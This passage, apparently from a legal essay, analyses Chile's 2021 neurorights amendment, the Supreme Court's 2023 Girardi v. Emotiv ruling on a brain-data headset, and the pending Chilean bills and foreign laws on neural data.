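The weakness of this approach is the phrase "most relevant cases", because someone has to identify the cases left over. Judging by the objections above, these probably include mental states inferred without any brain measurement, and workers who consent because they fear for their jobs. Both gaps also exist outside neurotechnology, and the 2021 paragraph closes neither. *Neuroprotección* (Arab, 2026), a newspaper column about Meta, still described neuroprotection as the principle missing from Chile's digital policy almost five years after Congress put it in the Constitution.

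## The record since 2021: courts, regulators and legislators

Guido Girardi, the senator who had led the reform, brought the first case under the new paragraph. In March 2022 he received an Insight headset, which he had ordered from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The device is a headband with sensors that pick up the brain's electrical activity, which it uses to produce data on the wearer's gestures, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. The case concerned Emotiv's handling of Girardi's recordings, and on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete them (Rol 105.065-2023).

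### Girardi against Emotiv

According to the judgment of the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), Girardi had to open an account in Emotiv's data cloud and install a program on his computer before he could record anything. He accepted the company's terms both times. He chose the free licence, and because only paying users could export recordings, he couldn't export his own data, while Emotiv kept all of it.

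He complained mostly about the risk that someone might hack the data, trace them back to him, sell them or reuse them for purposes he hadn't agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain information for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account. He argued that this violated his right to have data cancelled under Law 19.628, the 1999 data protection statute. He invoked Article 19 No. 1 on integrity, No. 4 on privacy, No. 6 on freedom of conscience and No. 24 on property. He wanted Emotiv to delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling Insight in Chile until it had done so.

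Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his brain data, had never withdrawn that consent although he could have at any time, and hadn't answered the company's emails. It said the research copies were encrypted and fully anonymous, so they counted as statistical data under Law 19.628 and fell outside the statute. It also accused him of using the courts for other ends, because the dangers he listed were hypothetical and common to any online service. Girardi hadn't shown that his data had been leaked or sold, but he didn't need to, because a protection action also covers threats to a right.

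The Santiago Court of Appeals asked the authorities about Insight. The Institute of Public Health, which controls medicines and medical devices, answered that the device needed neither authorisation nor registration, and the health ministry agreed. The customs service said that the device required a customs destination certificate and reported finding none. The court ruled against Girardi on 24 May 2023, but he won on appeal in the Supreme Court's Third Chamber.

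The Supreme Court's reasoning, written by Justice Ángela Vivanco, is strongest on consent. Law 20.120, on scientific research on human beings, requires prior, express, free and informed consent. The person must sign it, and the researchers must seek it again if the terms change. Emotiv left this requirement out of its argument about statistics. A customer who buys a device and accepts its terms hasn't agreed to take part in research, which the Court held requires specific consent that states the research's purpose.

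The Court reasoned that the brain's electrical activity used to be entirely private and that doctors measured it only in medical settings. It concluded that the competent authority must therefore examine such technology before anyone sells it in Chile. It held that Emotiv had violated Nos. 1 and 4 by selling Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. The Court made no finding on freedom of conscience or property.

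The court ordered the health and customs authorities to evaluate the device and ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it had stored from Girardi's use of the device. It didn't order a new privacy policy or suspend sales, so other Chilean users got no direct benefit.

### How much the new paragraph contributed

The Court quoted the 2021 paragraph in full and called it a "direct mandate of protection". It then turned to international texts, including two UNESCO declarations, without asking what "brain activity" covers or what special protection requires. When it named the rights that Emotiv had violated, it described No. 1 as the right to physical and psychic integrity, which predates the amendment. This fits the reading of the amendment as guidance for judges applying older guarantees.

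Without the amendment, the Court's reasoning on consent would still hold, because it rests on a 2006 statute, and so would its finding on privacy, which rests on No. 4. The Court could also have ordered deletion under Law 19.628, although it would have had to answer Emotiv's point that Girardi never asked for it. The duty to examine the device before sale is much harder to explain without the amendment, since the health authority had told the courts that the law required no such thing. The amendment probably made its main difference here. But it requires Congress to write rules of this kind, and the Court in effect asked an agency to act as if Congress had already done so.

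Belisario, Villavicencio and Zúñiga rightly criticize the ruling on this point in *Neuroderechos en Chile*. They write that the Court contradicted the health authority, anticipated the pending neurorights bill and never identified a legal basis for the agency's new task.

The three critics also think the Court applied the wrong statute. In their view, it should have decided whether brain data are personal data and whether they are sensitive, then ordered deletion under the right to cancel. Their point about classifying the data is strong, because the Court left open whether brain data are sensitive, and a finding that they are would have been useful to users of every headset. But the Court had a better reason for using the research law than the critics acknowledge. Emotiv was relying on an exception in the data law, so a court that applied only that law might have let the company keep its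 research copies.

The critics also call the ruling logically incoherent, and the remedy does fit the violation badly. If Emotiv's fault was to sell a device that nobody had examined, it isn't obvious why it should delete one man's recordings. The passage on consent provides a reason, which is that Emotiv had no valid permission to keep those recordings for research, but the Court never spelled this out. The remedy is also hard to apply to the research copies, because Emotiv can delete Girardi's only if it can tell which are his, and in that case they were never anonymous.

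Their last complaint is that the case was a *mise en scène* to give the neurorights bill legitimacy, brought by Girardi, a doctor and former senator who understood the risks and accepted them. This is a weak objection to the legal result, since every buyer faced the same terms and a defective consent to research is defective whoever gives it. It is a much better reason to be careful with the case as evidence, because the amendment's main sponsor picked the product and brought the claim. The Court also made no finding on what Emotiv's software can infer from a recording, and in Chile a judgment binds only the parties to it. Girardi's success is therefore little guide to how an ordinary user would fare against another company, or how a court would treat a device that alters the brain.

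Amunátegui Perelló reads both the amendment and the ruling more generously. He finds in the amendment the principle that technology must serve people, and two rights, the privacy of neural data and cognitive liberty. By cognitive liberty he means that nobody may manipulate the neural activity underlying a person's consciousness. He thinks the case shows that the constitutional protection works even before Congress passes a statute. He adds that even European data protection law isn't enough, because it wouldn't treat brain data as especially sensitive when a company collects them outside medicine.

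The case gives some support to his first right but none to his second, because Insight only reads signals. He also writes that the Court gave neural data the status of sensitive data, a classification that doesn't appear in the judgment. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo (2026), in *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos*, also credit the Court with two points that aren't in the judgment: a call for clear regulatory frameworks and a refusal to accept standard-form contracts for such devices.

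### The health authority's answer

The Institute of Public Health evaluated Insight and concluded, as it had before the ruling, that the product wasn't a medical device and lay outside its ordinary jurisdiction. According to Stanford Law School, the agency based the classification in its March 2024 technical report on whether the manufacturer intends a device for medical purposes. Emotiv offers Insight for research and personal use, and doesn't present it as a tool for diagnosis or treatment. A resolution of 31 May 2024 determined the product's status under the health rules.

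The Court had thus demanded a review by an authority that turned out to have no power over the product. The test also depends a good deal on how the manufacturer presents its product, so two headsets with the same sensors can fall under different rules because one company mentions diagnosis in its marketing and the other mentions meditation.

The consequences are most serious for information that software infers from brain signals. Besides the raw signals, Insight supplies performance metrics, detects facial expressions and lets users operate things by "mental command". The deletion order was broad enough to cover any scores stored in Girardi's account, but the Court didn't discuss scores specifically. If a company deleted a customer's raw signals after a week but kept a daily rating of her stress and later sold it to an insurer, Article 19 would very likely cover the rating. However, the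 health authority wouldn't deal with it, because the headset isn't a medical device, and no other agency is clearly responsible. The customer could bring a protection action if she found out about the sale.

### Three laws that have not arrived

**The neurorights bill** would close much of this gap. In the version Amunátegui Perelló describes, anyone using a neurotechnology on people would first have to register it with the Institute of Public Health, whatever its purpose. The agency could restrict or ban uses that influence people's conduct without their consent, exploit the weaknesses of particular groups, extract data without permission, or harm the brain's capacity to develop, above all in children. Commercial users would need specific, written and revocable consent from customers. Outside therapy, a device's effects would have to be reversible.

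The bill would also let a consumer who suffers harm sue the producer, the importer or the operator without proving negligence. Negligence would be close to impossible to prove with a technology this complex. The bill would also create new crimes, such as secretly changing someone's will on a particular matter.

Belisario, Villavicencio and Zúñiga object that the bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it covers deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and the monitoring of patients under anaesthesia. They fear that its consent rule would exclude people who can't communicate, who may need a brain–computer interface more than anyone. The version that Amunátegui Perelló quotes resolves much of this. It allows consent from whoever may legally decide for the person, and it leaves medical treatment under the ordinary rules for patients. The broad definition is still a problem for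 registration, because hospitals would depend on an agency that has never handled most of these uses as a single category.

The three critics thought the bill was unlikely to be revived. But in April 2026 the science commission of the Chamber of Deputies was hearing presentations on it and had scheduled a session with experts, including Rafael Yuste. As of December 2026, these committee hearings in the second chamber are the bill's last confirmed stage.

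**The AI bill**, number 16821-19 (merged by Congress with number 15869-19), has also passed one chamber. *22. MOVIMIENTOS PROYECTOS SEMANAS DEL 15 AL 19 DE JUNIO* (2026), a list of pending bills from CNC, Chile's national chamber of commerce, places it in second reading in the Senate in mid-June 2026. It was before the Future Challenges commission, where the constitutional amendment had begun. The bill relates to the brain mainly through the issue of manipulation. The neurorights bill took three of its four grounds for a ban from the European Union's draft AI rules. If the AI bill adopts the same European prohibitions, it could cover manipulative headset software even while the neurorights bill is still pending. It would do less to regulate a device that uses simple stimulation without AI.

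**The data protection law**, Law 21.719, is the furthest advanced of the three. Congress has passed it, and it will replace the 1999 rules and create an agency that can investigate and fine companies, which would give headset users a regulator to turn to. As Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo explain, people will be able to complain without a lawyer. Fines can reach 20,000 monthly tax units, a Chilean unit of account that rises with inflation, and three times that for repeat offenders.

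The new law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, with the agency in place six months earlier. In August, Marusic reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026) that the agency still didn't exist and that associations of large companies therefore wanted a postponement. The government proposed a twelve-month delay, to 1 December 2027, according to TVN's *Recomendaciones ante la inminente entrada en vigencia de la Ley de Protección* (2026). Congress settled on 15 October 2027, the date given in 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026).

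The Chamber's vote left the postponement bill ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (19 November 2026). The bill also brings forward the appointment of the agency's council. If the government published it before 1 December, the 1999 statute still governs Emotiv and its competitors.

Even after it takes effect, Law 21.719 may not settle the question that the Supreme Court avoided. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo write that an "article 6" makes neural data a special category of sensitive health data. They don't make clear which statute they mean or quote the article, although they quote several definitions from the new law in full. One of those definitions would help a company in Emotiv's position, because data stop being personal once someone has irreversibly cut their link to a person. Emotiv made much the same argument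 in 2023 and lost because of the research law. Under the new law, a dispute like Girardi's would probably depend on whether anyone could still trace a brain recording back to the person whose brain was recorded, which was the first risk Girardi listed.

### Who has followed Chile

Many people abroad cite the amendment, but legal texts that copy its wording are hard to find. The Latin American Parliament, a regional body of legislators whose texts bind no state, has issued a model law on neurorights. The model law is a template for an ordinary statute, which a country could adopt in full without amending its constitution, so its Chilean counterpart is the neurorights bill rather than the amendment.

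Spain's Charter of Digital Rights looks closer to Chile's amendment, because it has a chapter on neurotechnology that leaves the conditions and limits of its use to legislation. A common source best explains the resemblance. The charter dates from July 2021, before Chile's Congress had agreed on the amendment's final text, and Amunátegui Perelló traces both the chapter and the Chilean motion to the Morningside Group. The charter covers more than Chile's paragraph does, including identity, bias and mental enhancement, but it is weaker. He calls it a toothless tiger because it provides only that the law *may* regulate these matters and isn't legally binding.

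Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo compare Chile with Uruguay, Spain and Italy, and identify no foreign text that adopts the Chilean wording. For Uruguay, they rely on older law, namely a 2008 data protection statute and a constitutional clause that recognises unlisted rights inherent in human personality. Their section on Spain mostly repeats Yuste's five rights.

In 2009 an appeal court in Trieste, Italy, gave a man with schizophrenia the largest available reduction in his sentence for a killing, after his experts presented genetic evidence of a tendency to aggression when provoked. The case concerned criminal responsibility and had no bearing on who may collect brain data, but Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo treat it as a precedent for the Emotiv ruling.

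The Chilean ruling drew a lot of attention from scholars in Italy for a single deletion order, though scholarly attention is far from legislation. *Neuroderechos en Chile* mentions a conference in Chieti in November 2023, three months after the judgment, and a special journal issue in March 2024 with contributions from twelve academics.

Some legislators elsewhere have taken a simpler approach to brain data, working through existing data statutes. Colorado amended its privacy statute in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive. A Brazilian bill would do the same in that country's general data protection law. It would cover information about the central nervous system from both invasive and non-invasive devices, and would require express and specific consent to collect it. Both measures address a question that Chile's Supreme Court left open.
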